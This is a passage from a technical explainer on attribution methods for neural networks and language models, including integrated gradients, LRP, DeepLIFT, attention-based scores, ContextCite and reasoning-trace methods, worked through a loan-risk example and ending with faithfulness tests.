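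If the model has a gradient and only small changes matter, the gradient gives the scores without sampling noise. Shapley values are the better choice if the scores have to add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. We can regard both as linear approximations of the model, each over a different set of changes to the input.

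## Using gradients and signals passed backwards through a network

LIME and KernelSHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they have to run it many times to learn how it responds. If the model is a neural network, we can use the calculation inside it instead. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a total z into max(0, z).

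Each of these steps has a slope. Software can start from the output and work back layer by layer, multiplying the slopes along every connection and adding the results where connections meet. One backward pass gives the whole gradient, however many inputs the model has.

### What the plain gradient misses

For the loan applicant, the gradient is (4, 12, −1). It describes the effect of small changes, which can differ greatly from what each feature contributed to the prediction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so another dollar is better invested there. But if the person put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into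 the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000.

The gradient times input method calculates these contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. In a linear model without a constant, the products add up to the output. For the loan applicant they are (12, 24, −2), which add up to 34, although the output is 10. The formula gets its 12 points by multiplying debt by missed payments twice, and the method credits all 12 points to each of the three factors, so missed payments receives 24.

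A slope can also be zero for a feature that made all the difference. Take the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the output has risen from 0 to 1. This is saturation: the feature has already had its full effect, so a little more or less of it changes nothing. A saliency map, which usually shows the size of each pixel's slope without its sign, leaves such a pixel dark.

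Gradient times input can make the opposite mistake near a threshold. A unit that computes max(0, x − 10) outputs 0 at x = 9.9 and 0.1 at x = 10.1, but the score for x jumps from 0 to 10.1, and the bias gets a score of −10. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* found such jumps in a network that detected short patterns in simulated DNA. The score for a stretch of DNA rose suddenly once it matched a pattern well enough, and after that differed little between good matches and better ones. But on handwritten digits, gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, which suggests that saturation and thresholds seldom mattered there.

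### Adding up the slopes along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved the saturation problem by using the slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. Suppose we make this journey in many small steps along a straight line. At each step, the output changes by about the sum, over all features, of the slope times the feature's small change. We credit each of these products to its feature and add up the credits at the end. As the steps shrink, each feature's total approaches its integrated gradient,

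IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the journey completed. The integral is the average slope along the way. Completeness follows directly, because the credits at each step add up to the change in the output and the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′).

In the saturation example, the slope is 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so its score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

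For the loan applicant with the zero baseline, the point at fraction α is (3α, 2α, 2α).

- Debt has a slope of m² = 4α², which averages 4/3. Debt changes by 3, so it scores 4.
- Missed payments have a slope of 2dm = 12α², which averages 4. They change by 2, so they score 8.
- Years in the job have a slope of −1 throughout and change by 2, so they score −2.

If we start from the typical approved applicant instead, the point is (1 + 2α, 1 + α, 2). The slope for debt averages 7/3 and debt changes by 2, giving 14/3. The slope for missed payments averages 19/3 and they change by 1, giving 19/3. Years in the job don't change, so they score 0. The scores add up to 11, as they should.

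#### Why the split is 1 to 2

From the zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the 12 shared points into 4 for debt and 8 for missed payments, while Shapley values give each 6. Integrated gradients gives missed payments more because they are squared in d·m². At any point on the straight line, 1% more debt raises d·m² by 1%, but 1% more missed payments raises it by about 2%. Debt and missed payments grow in proportion along the line, so missed payments receive twice as much credit at every step.

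Shapley values can't reflect this because each feature moves to its full value in one jump. If the lender used 2·d·m − y instead, the applicant's risk score would still be 10 and the Shapley values would still be (6, 6, −2), but integrated gradients would change from (4, 8, −2) to (6, 6, −2).

The extra information comes from the points between the baseline and the input, and some of those points can't describe a real applicant, since nobody has 0.7 missed payments. Two formulas that give the same output for every possible applicant could therefore still have different integrated gradients. In an image, each intermediate pixel value at least makes sense on its own, though the whole image may not.

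#### What other paths change

Every path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the same total, but the path determines how that total is divided among the features. The six orders that we averaged to get the Shapley values (6, 6, −2) are such paths, each changing one feature at a time. A single curved path can give the same scores. On one such path, debt has reached only a quarter of its final value when missed payments have reached half of theirs.

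Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with axioms. Two of these motivated the method:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this at x = 2 in the saturation example.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they calculate it.

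Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness and linearity, and gives a score of zero to any feature the function doesn't depend on. These properties hold for other paths too, but the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

This uniqueness is limited, because Shapley values also meet all these conditions by averaging over several paths. The two methods can disagree even about a simple function such as min(x₁, x₂). Along the straight line from a zero baseline to the input (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller value, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

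The name of a software tool can be misleading about which scores it computes. GradientSHAP, for example, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. With zero as the only baseline, it scores the loan applicant's inputs (4, 8, −2), which are not the Shapley values.

#### Computing it

Computers approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. With a single point, at the input, the sum is gradient times input. With 20 equally spaced points, each at the end of its step, the loan scores add up to 10.9, and with 300 they add up to 10.06. Measuring the slope in the middle of each step instead gives a total of 9.99 with only 20 points.

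Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. This check can reveal errors, which it can't do for sampled Shapley values.

The scores also exposed a fault in a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a target. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores even though their neighbours differed, because the network's design never fully combined information about atoms with information about their bonds. In another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the scores showed that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

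#### Recent variations on the path

On images, integrating along a straight line often produces speckled maps because a deep network's gradients fluctuate along the path. Several methods therefore change the path. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. Guided integrated gradients adjusts its path according to the gradients along the way, but Sarpong and Commey note that it no longer guarantees equal scores for interchangeable features.

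*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) splits the image into components with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, and adds the broad structure before the fine detail. It reports cleaner maps with almost no extra computation. Cleaner maps are easier to read, but they don't by themselves show that the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

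*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the line and averages the scores over many baselines along it. If we spread these baselines evenly between zero and the loan applicant, the scores are (3, 6, −1). They add up to 8 rather than the full 10 points, because the average output of these baselines is 2.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad reduces speckle by averaging the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods often got even the sign of a pixel's effect wrong on a large image network, so the scores were very noisy.

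In the loan example, the average slopes for noise of spread s are (4 + s², 12, −1), the same as in the simplified version of LIME. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is also the exact gradient of a smoothed model, which averages the original model's output over noisy copies of each input. SmoothGrad therefore gains stability by explaining a slightly different model. Many versions average the sizes of the slopes, ignoring their signs. Years in the job would then score +1 instead of −1, and the result would no longer be the gradient of any smoothed model.

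Averaging helps with saturation only if the noise reaches the sloping part of the function. In the earlier example at x = 2, the average slope is about 0.02 when the noise has a spread of 0.5, and about 0.16 when the spread is 1. The scores also don't add up to a fixed total, and the user has to choose the amount of noise.

### Grad-CAM

Image networks contain layers of feature maps. Each map is a grid that records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Maps in late layers respond to complex patterns, such as faces, but their grids are much coarser than the original image. Grad-CAM scores the places in one of these layers, usually the last that still has a grid, in three steps:

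1. For each map, average the slope of the class's raw score over all positions. This average is the map's weight.
2. At each position, multiply the value of every map by its weight and add up the results.
3. Replace negative totals with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

Suppose one map responds to dog faces and another to balls, and their weights for the class "dog" are 2 and −1. A position where the maps have values of 3 and 1 gets 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. A position where they have values of 0 and 4 gets −4, which Grad-CAM displays as 0.

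The result is a smooth picture of the regions that support a particular class, and it takes only one backward pass. But the method discards evidence against the class, can't pick out individual pixels, and doesn't satisfy completeness.

Averaging the gradients can completely hide a map's influence. If a pattern raises the class score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its average gradient is zero and Grad-CAM gives it no weight. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each value by the gradient at its own position, which makes the heatmap less smooth. LayerCAM adds maps from earlier layers to recover detail. Score-CAM uses each map as a mask over the image instead of using gradients, but it has to run the network once for every map.

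### Passing relevance backwards

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, replaced slopes with shares. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output as the total relevance and divides it among the units of the layer before. Those units divide their shares in turn, until all the relevance has reached the inputs. In the basic rule, unit k passes to unit i the amount

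Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, aᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight between them, and the sum runs over all the units that feed into k.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. Two hidden units each apply a ReLU to one input, which leaves these positive values unchanged. The output unit subtracts the second value and a bias of 1 from the first, then applies another ReLU, so the output is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The hidden units contributed 3 and −1, a total of 2, so they receive 3/2 and −1/2 of the output's relevance and pass it on to x₁ and x₂. The inputs' scores are therefore (1.5, −0.5), which add up to the output of 1.

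#### Two networks with the same outputs

A second network subtracts the 1 in the first hidden unit instead, so that unit outputs max(0, x₁ − 1) = 2 and the output unit has no bias. This network gives the same output as the first for every input. But its hidden units contribute 2 and −1, a total of 1, so the scores are (2, −1). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

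Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair to show that LRP violates implementation invariance. This is a serious fault if we want to explain a decision, because training could have produced either network and an applicant's explanation shouldn't depend on which one it produced. An engineer studying how a particular network works may mind less. Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as implementation invariant, but this example contradicts that for the basic rule.

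#### When LRP equals gradient times input

The basic rule divides all of a unit's relevance among its inputs and gives none to the bias. Ancona and colleagues analysed a version that counts the bias as another contributor. In the first network, the inputs then contribute 3 and −1 and the bias contributes −1, so the inputs score 3 and −1, and −1 stays at the bias. The second network gives the same scores, which equal gradient times input because the slopes are 1 and −1.

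Ancona and colleagues proved that this holds for every network whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, apart from the tiny constant ε that LRP adds to the denominator to prevent division by zero. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. For such networks, this version of LRP fails in the same cases as gradient times input, including saturation.

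The two methods give different scores when a network uses other activation functions. This version of LRP uses a unit's output divided by its total in place of the slope. The logistic function outputs about 0.5 for a total of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores on networks with such units.

#### Other rules for sharing

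Keeping the total constant does not guarantee sensible scores. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If two features contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. These scores add up to 2, but the second feature has a positive score even though it lowered the output.

Users of LRP often apply different rules in different parts of the network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), for instance, uses the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle layers, and a third rule near the inputs. It describes the γ-rule as particularly robust. The γ-rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. With γ = 1, the contributions to the output of our second network change from 2 and −1 to 4 and −1, and the scores change from (2, −1) to about (1.33, −0.33). As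 γ grows, the scores approach (1, 0), so the evidence against the output disappears. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) instead splits each layer into two streams with no negative weights before applying LRP.

The rules so far cover sums, but the loan formula also contains products. One rule, which researchers derived for language models, gives each of two factors half of their product's relevance. Under this rule, the order of multiplication changes the explanation but not the risk score. The basic rule first divides the applicant's 10 points into 12 for d·m² and −2 for years in the job. If the computer multiplies debt by the square of missed payments, the scores for debt, missed payments and years in the job are (6, 6, −2). If it multiplies debt by missed payments and the result by missed payments again, they are (3, 9, −2).

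This matters for a recent attempt to make LRP easier to use. Existing software needs new rules for each new kind of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead gives rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, from which software builds the layers. These rules covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 network designs. On one image network, the tool scored slightly higher than specialised software in a faithfulness test, 1.77 against 1.69. But for additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest sharing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute size. In the loan formula, this would give years in the job a positive score, about +1.4, although they lowered the risk.

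### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also passes shares backwards, but it divides up the change from a baseline instead of the output itself. The software first runs the network on the baseline and stores the output of every unit. In the simplest version, the Rescale rule, it then replaces each unit's slope with

(change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's total).

In our first network, the output unit's total rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio is ½, so the changes of 3 and −1 become scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The second network gives (2, −1), so DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance too. But DeepLIFT handles saturation, because the ratio compares two distant points instead of measuring the slope where the function is flat. In the earlier example, it gives x the full score of 1.

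Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline equals LRP when a network has no biases and each unit's function outputs 0 when its total input is 0. They also found that DeepLIFT's scores were usually close to those of integrated gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) explains that this is because DeepLIFT's Rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. The two methods can differ when we chain the layers together, as in our second network, where integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5).

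The Rescale rule can still give all the credit to one of two necessary features. A network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂), where the max is a ReLU. For the input (3, 1), the rule gives x₁ a score of 3 − 3 = 0 and x₂ a score of 1. The RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative parts of each unit's input and averages each part's effect over the two orders of adding them. In this example, x₁ contributes 2.5 to the ReLU's output and x₂ contributes −0.5. The network subtracts that output, so the final scores are 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and −(−0.5) = 0.5 for x₂, the same as the Shapley values.

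*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* found that RevealCancel worked best for identifying the pixels that distinguish one handwritten digit from another. But in the DNA network, it added noise when the researchers used it in every layer, so they kept the Rescale rule in the early layers.

The Rescale rule still has trouble with products. Ancona and colleagues give the example max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂). At (3, 1) the output is 2, but DeepLIFT, applied as they describe, gives each input a score of 2, for a total of 4. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, often multiply signals in this way, and in those networks DeepLIFT's scores differed from those of integrated gradients and were not meaningful.

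Guided backpropagation, an older method, works like the gradient but discards every negative signal that reaches a ReLU on the way back. In our first network, x₂ therefore scores 0, although raising it lowers the output. Some software multiplies these scores by a Grad-CAM map to get sharper pictures, which have the same fault. Randomisation tests of saliency maps later raised further doubts about the method.

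### What each method costs

We can compare costs by counting passes, where one pass means running the network forwards once and backwards once.

| Method | Passes for one prediction | Total of the scores | Loan scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | Not fixed | 4, 12, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | Not fixed | 12, 24, −2 |
| SmoothGrad, spread 1 | 1 per noisy copy | Not fixed | 5, 12, −1 |
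| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Usually 20 to 300 | Output minus baseline output | 4, 8, −2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | Not fixed | Needs feature maps |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | Output | 6, 6, −2 or 3, 9, −2, with the product rule |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1, plus a forward run on the baseline | Output minus baseline output, except with products | Not reliable for products |

None of these counts grows with the number of features. By contrast, a single Shapley ordering for an image of 100 by 100 pixels needs about 10,000 forward runs, and a good estimate needs many orderings. A lender explaining one refusal can easily run 300 passes, so it has little reason to accept DeepLIFT's approximation to save time. The time saved matters more to someone who wants scores for millions of predictions.

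## Scoring the words in a language model's prompt

The methods so far explain a single number, but a language model produces text. It writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and what it has already written. To score the words in a prompt, we first have to turn the reply into a number, decide how much text counts as one feature, and choose how to remove a feature.

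### From a text to a number

The simplest choice is to explain one token, such as "refuse" in a reply about a loan. For a longer reply y to a prompt x, we can multiply the probabilities of its tokens or, equivalently, add their logarithms:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

To measure the effect of some words in the prompt, we keep the reply fixed and recalculate its log-probability without those words. Suppose a model answers with a three-token name and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, so the whole name has a probability of 0.36. If we remove the sentence that mentions this person, the first probability might fall to 0.05. The other two might not change, because the model can complete the name once it has the beginning. The name's log-probability then falls by 2.3, entirely because of the first token.

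Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, score whole sentences because a single token often has little clear meaning outside its sentence. Their method also handles commercial models that return text without probabilities. They train a second model on many prompts and replies to judge which sentences belong together, then use it to pick out the influential sentences in a new prompt. This requires no further queries to the original model, but it relies on patterns across many replies instead of an experiment on the reply being explained.

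Removing a word from a prompt raises the same problem as removing a feature from a table. We can delete the word or overwrite it with a special token, such as the one that marks the end of a text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the reply's probability over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. This is a conditional value function in which the language model supplies the replacements.

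Long prompts make these methods require a lot of computation. A prompt of 5,000 tokens contains about 12.5 million pairs that could interact, and a single Shapley ordering would take 5,000 runs of the model. Long replies add more computation when a method explains each output token separately. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours for one reply of 5,000 tokens. Removing one token at a time fails if the prompt gives the same fact twice, since the model needs only one copy.

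### Are attention weights an explanation?

Language models already compute numbers that look like an attribution. In an attention layer, each position in the text collects information from other positions. The model computes a raw score for each of them and converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. It then multiplies the information from each position, called its value, by that position's weight and adds up the results. Researchers often coloured the words of a text by their attention weights and presented the picture as an explanation.

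A high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Suppose two words have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 1 and 20. The first word contributes 0.9 to the total and the second contributes 2.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in recurrent networks with one attention layer. The networks classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

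Neither was consistently true. The average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the data. Gradients and the scores from removing one word at a time agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but the network gave the same output of 0.01 with weights that emphasised "was".

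The correlation with gradients was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, for a simpler network that processed each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network's state at one position also holds information about the surrounding words, so a weight on that position applies to more than the word there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped the weights one text at a time without changing the rest of the network, although training had fitted all the parts to each other. They first made all attention weights equal. The networks did about as well as before on two collections of news texts, so those data sets couldn't be used to test claims about attention. They then trained complete networks to imitate the original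 predictions with different attention weights, and gave both sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word separately. That network did better with the original weights, which suggests that they had captured something about which words matter.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a later attempt to extend the test. Training substitute networks produced different attention weights for classification, but not for question answering or inference between sentences.

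The exchange established that attention weights alone can't show why a model gave its output, but not that they are useless. A single weight is even harder to interpret in today's many-layered models, because each position in the later layers mixes information from much of the text. Yet attention did well in a comparison by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They ranked words by various methods, then measured how much removing the top words degraded the model's answer and how well keeping only those words preserved it. On all three data sets, a simple attention score came second, ahead of integrated gradients. Attention weights are therefore a reasonable first guess about which words to test by removal.

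### Passing relevance through attention

AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It starts with the raw score of one output token and works back to the prompt with a rule for each kind of step:

1. Where the network adds up contributions, each one gets a proportional share of the relevance.
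2. Where it multiplies an attention weight by a value, each factor gets half.
3. Where it converts raw scores into attention weights, raw score aᵢ gets aᵢ(Rᵢ − wᵢ ΣR), where wᵢ is the attention weight, Rᵢ is that weight's relevance and ΣR is the relevance of all the weights together.
4. Where it rescales a position's numbers to a standard size, the relevance passes through unchanged.
5. At the prompt, the relevance of all the numbers that encode a token adds up to the token's score.

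The third rule accounts for words sharing a fixed amount of attention. In the example above, the two products are 0.9 and 2, so the attention weights receive 0.45 and 1. If the raw scores were 2.2 and 0, the first would receive 2.2 · (0.45 − 0.9 · 1.45), or about −1.9. This is negative because more attention to the first word would mean less for the second, which has the larger value.

The second raw score receives 0, so the total is no longer 1.45 and completeness fails. The split between the words is also partly arbitrary, because adding 1 to both raw scores would change what they receive to about −2.7 and 0.9 without changing the attention weights. Like other forms of LRP, the method takes little compute because it needs only one pass.

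### Dropping sentences from the context

ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't look inside the model. It applies the idea of LIME to the sentences of a document that the model used for its reply:

1. Let the model reply to the full prompt, and keep this reply.
2. Make a few dozen versions of the document, each with a random selection of sentences left out.
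3. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would give the original reply, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. The coefficients are the scores.

The fit uses the lasso, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. As a result, a few dozen runs can be enough even for a long document.

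Suppose a lender describes our loan applicant in three sentences, one each for debt, missed payments and years in the job, and the model's log-odds of replying "refuse" follow the loan formula, with a missing sentence counting as zero. If we try all eight combinations and leave out the lasso, the scores are (6, 6, −2). Because the surrogate only adds up a separate contribution from each sentence, it predicts log-odds of 7 for the full prompt, although the true value is 10. The scores equal the Shapley values here because no interaction involves more than two sentences. If three sentences added 12 points only when all three were present, and nothing otherwise, each would score 3 instead of its Shapley value of 4.

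A high score means that a sentence made the reply more likely, but not that it supports the reply, since the model may have misinterpreted it. A sentence that states the answer can also score near zero if the model had already learned the answer in training. The scores therefore help explain why the model gave a reply, but checking whether the reply is true requires a source that supports it.

### Influence that passes through the model's own reasoning

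Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer may follow so directly from this reasoning that the prompt hardly affects the answer's probability. Pan and colleagues showed this by applying AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B, an open model, on a task that required finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of the prompt's key words that ranked in the top tenth by attribution fell from 26% to below 10%.

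AttnLRP isn't necessarily wrong here, because the answer does come directly from the reasoning. But a reader usually wants to know which facts in the prompt led to the answer.

Suppose a model first writes that the loan applicant has a poor credit record and then answers "refuse". Of the influence on the answer, 90% comes from that reasoning sentence and 10% comes directly from the debt. Half of the influence on the reasoning sentence comes from the debt and half from the missed payments. If we count only direct influence on the answer, the debt gets 10% and the missed payments get nothing. If we multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths, the debt gets 10% + 90% · 50% = 55% and the missed payments get 45%.

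*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this calculation for complete replies. For each generated sentence, its method scores all the text before it, replaces negative scores with zero, and scales the rest to add up to 1. It then combines the paths. The method made several existing attribution methods more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. But without negative scores, it can't show that the applicant's years in the job counted against a refusal.

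FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, makes such tracing fast enough for long replies:

1. Score everything that came before the answer, treating all the answer's tokens as one target.
2. Take the reasoning tokens as the next target, with each token weighted by the score it has just received.
3. Score what these reasoning tokens drew on.
4. Add the prompt's scores from both rounds, after multiplying the second by the share of influence that had gone to the reasoning.

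One round of tracing back is usually enough. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest earlier method.

Stopping early can miss evidence that reaches the answer by many weak routes. VTRACE, a method for models that also read images, adds up all routes at once (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Evidence*). In one photograph, a police officer's cap was important to the answer, but it ranked 164th out of 176 image patches when only direct influence was counted. Following the single strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all routes raised it to 2nd.

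Multiplying shares assumes that influence passes on in proportion, which may be false. For example, a reasoning sentence could mention both the debt and the missed payments, while the answer depends only on the part about missed payments. Multiplying would still give the debt half of the credit.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by explaining the log-probability of the whole reply, including the reasoning. The method runs the model on the original prompt and on a masked one, then works backwards using the ratio of the two changes at each step, much as DeepLIFT does. Where two changing quantities are multiplied, it splits their joint effect equally between them. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the total change in log-probability. However, they describe what made the entire reply likely, including parts of the reasoning that had no effect on the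 final answer.

### The comparisons of 2026

Several more comparisons appeared in 2026, each with its own tests. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient-based methods by removing tokens from two standard text collections. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) used questions about stories and science, for which two other language models had marked the relevant words.

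| Comparison | Model | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Finding facts in long texts, multi-step questions, mathematics | On one task that involved following variables, FlashTrace found 70% of the key tokens and AttnLRP 21% |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | The same examples, 1,243 in all | On that task, DeltaTrace found 94%, AttnLRP 83% and FlashTrace 72% |
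| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Known facts, reading comprehension, film reviews | Their method scored 28.1, 74.8 and 30.2 overall; the best attention score got 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Six collections of questions about images | VTRACE improved the score for removing top-ranked tokens by 18.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Six models | Predicting words and translating | Their best methods led in 10 of 12 settings |

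The first two rows show how much the choice of test matters. Using the same model and texts, Pan and colleagues report that AttnLRP found 21% of the key tokens, while Liang and colleagues report 83%. Liang and colleagues explained only the tokens of the answer and ranked only the words of the passage. The two papers agree on AttnLRP's score when top-ranked tokens are removed.

The Information Flow Routes method also had uneven results. It came close to FlashTrace when Pan and colleagues removed top-ranked tokens, but it did worse than random scores on two of the three data sets that Jantsch and colleagues used. We therefore can't combine these results into one ranking. Someone choosing a method should look for a test that used a model and text length similar to their own and the same kind of output, or run one.

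### Training a model to handle missing words

Most of these tests replace words with a token or a row of zeros that the model never learned to treat as missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) changes the training instead. It presents Steerling-8B, a model that learned to write by filling in randomly masked tokens, and so learned to treat a mask as missing information. A word's score is how much the raw score of an output token drops when a mask replaces that word.

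Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under a stated set of interventions.
- Validity: the model's training covered the kind of altered inputs that these interventions create.

In their view, gradients fail the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while readers usually want to know what removing a word altogether would do. Replacing words with zeros fails the second condition.

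Masking during training solves the validity problem, but agreement still depends on which interventions we include. Our first attribution for the loan applicant, (12, 12, −2), correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But it predicts a drop of 24 for removing both debt and missed payments, when the actual drop is 12. If a language model were trained with masks, its output after each removal would be more trustworthy, but the scores for single words still wouldn't add up to the effect of removing those words together.

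The loss in performance appears moderate. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Retraining is the larger obstacle, because a lender who already uses another model would have to retrain at least part of it to get this benefit.

### SHAP on features inside the model

Attribution can also score features inside a language model instead of the words in its prompt. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a long list of features, few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as praise or complaint.

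In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP can identify which of these features matter. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and sentences from film reviews. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and computed SHAP scores for the classifier's output. Then they increased each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

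The size of the SHAP scores correlated weakly with the size of these effects (0.256), though more than chance would explain. For direction, meaning whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", the correlation was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights had a higher correlation for direction, at 0.41.

When the classifier was slightly more complex, the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but much less with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that their scores are right.

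Part of the gap may come from the test's design. The SHAP scores explained the classifier, but the interventions changed the language model, and the two may use the same features differently. Still, engineers face the same gap when they use such scores to decide which feature to strengthen or suppress, and they most need to know the direction of a feature's effect.

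## Testing whether scores reflect the model

Xie and Al-Moubayed found that their SHAP scores were poor guides by changing features inside the language model and measuring the effect. Only comparing SHAP with two other attribution methods would have reassured them. An attribution is faithful if it accurately represents the model's behaviour for the input it explains, and to judge that we need to compare it with something other than another attribution.

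Researchers can test attribution scores by removing features and measuring how the output changes, randomizing the model's weights to see whether the scores change, building cases where they already know the right answer, or altering the input slightly to see whether the scores stay about the same. A bad attribution can pass any one of these tests.

### Removing the features that scored highest

The most common test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. The results form a deletion curve, which should fall quickly if the scores are right. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so it should rise quickly. If Sₖ is the set of the k highest-scoring features out of n, the average heights of the two curves are

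deletion = (1/n) Σₖ f(x without Sₖ)

insertion = (1/n) Σₖ f(x with only Sₖ),

where baseline values replace whatever is missing.

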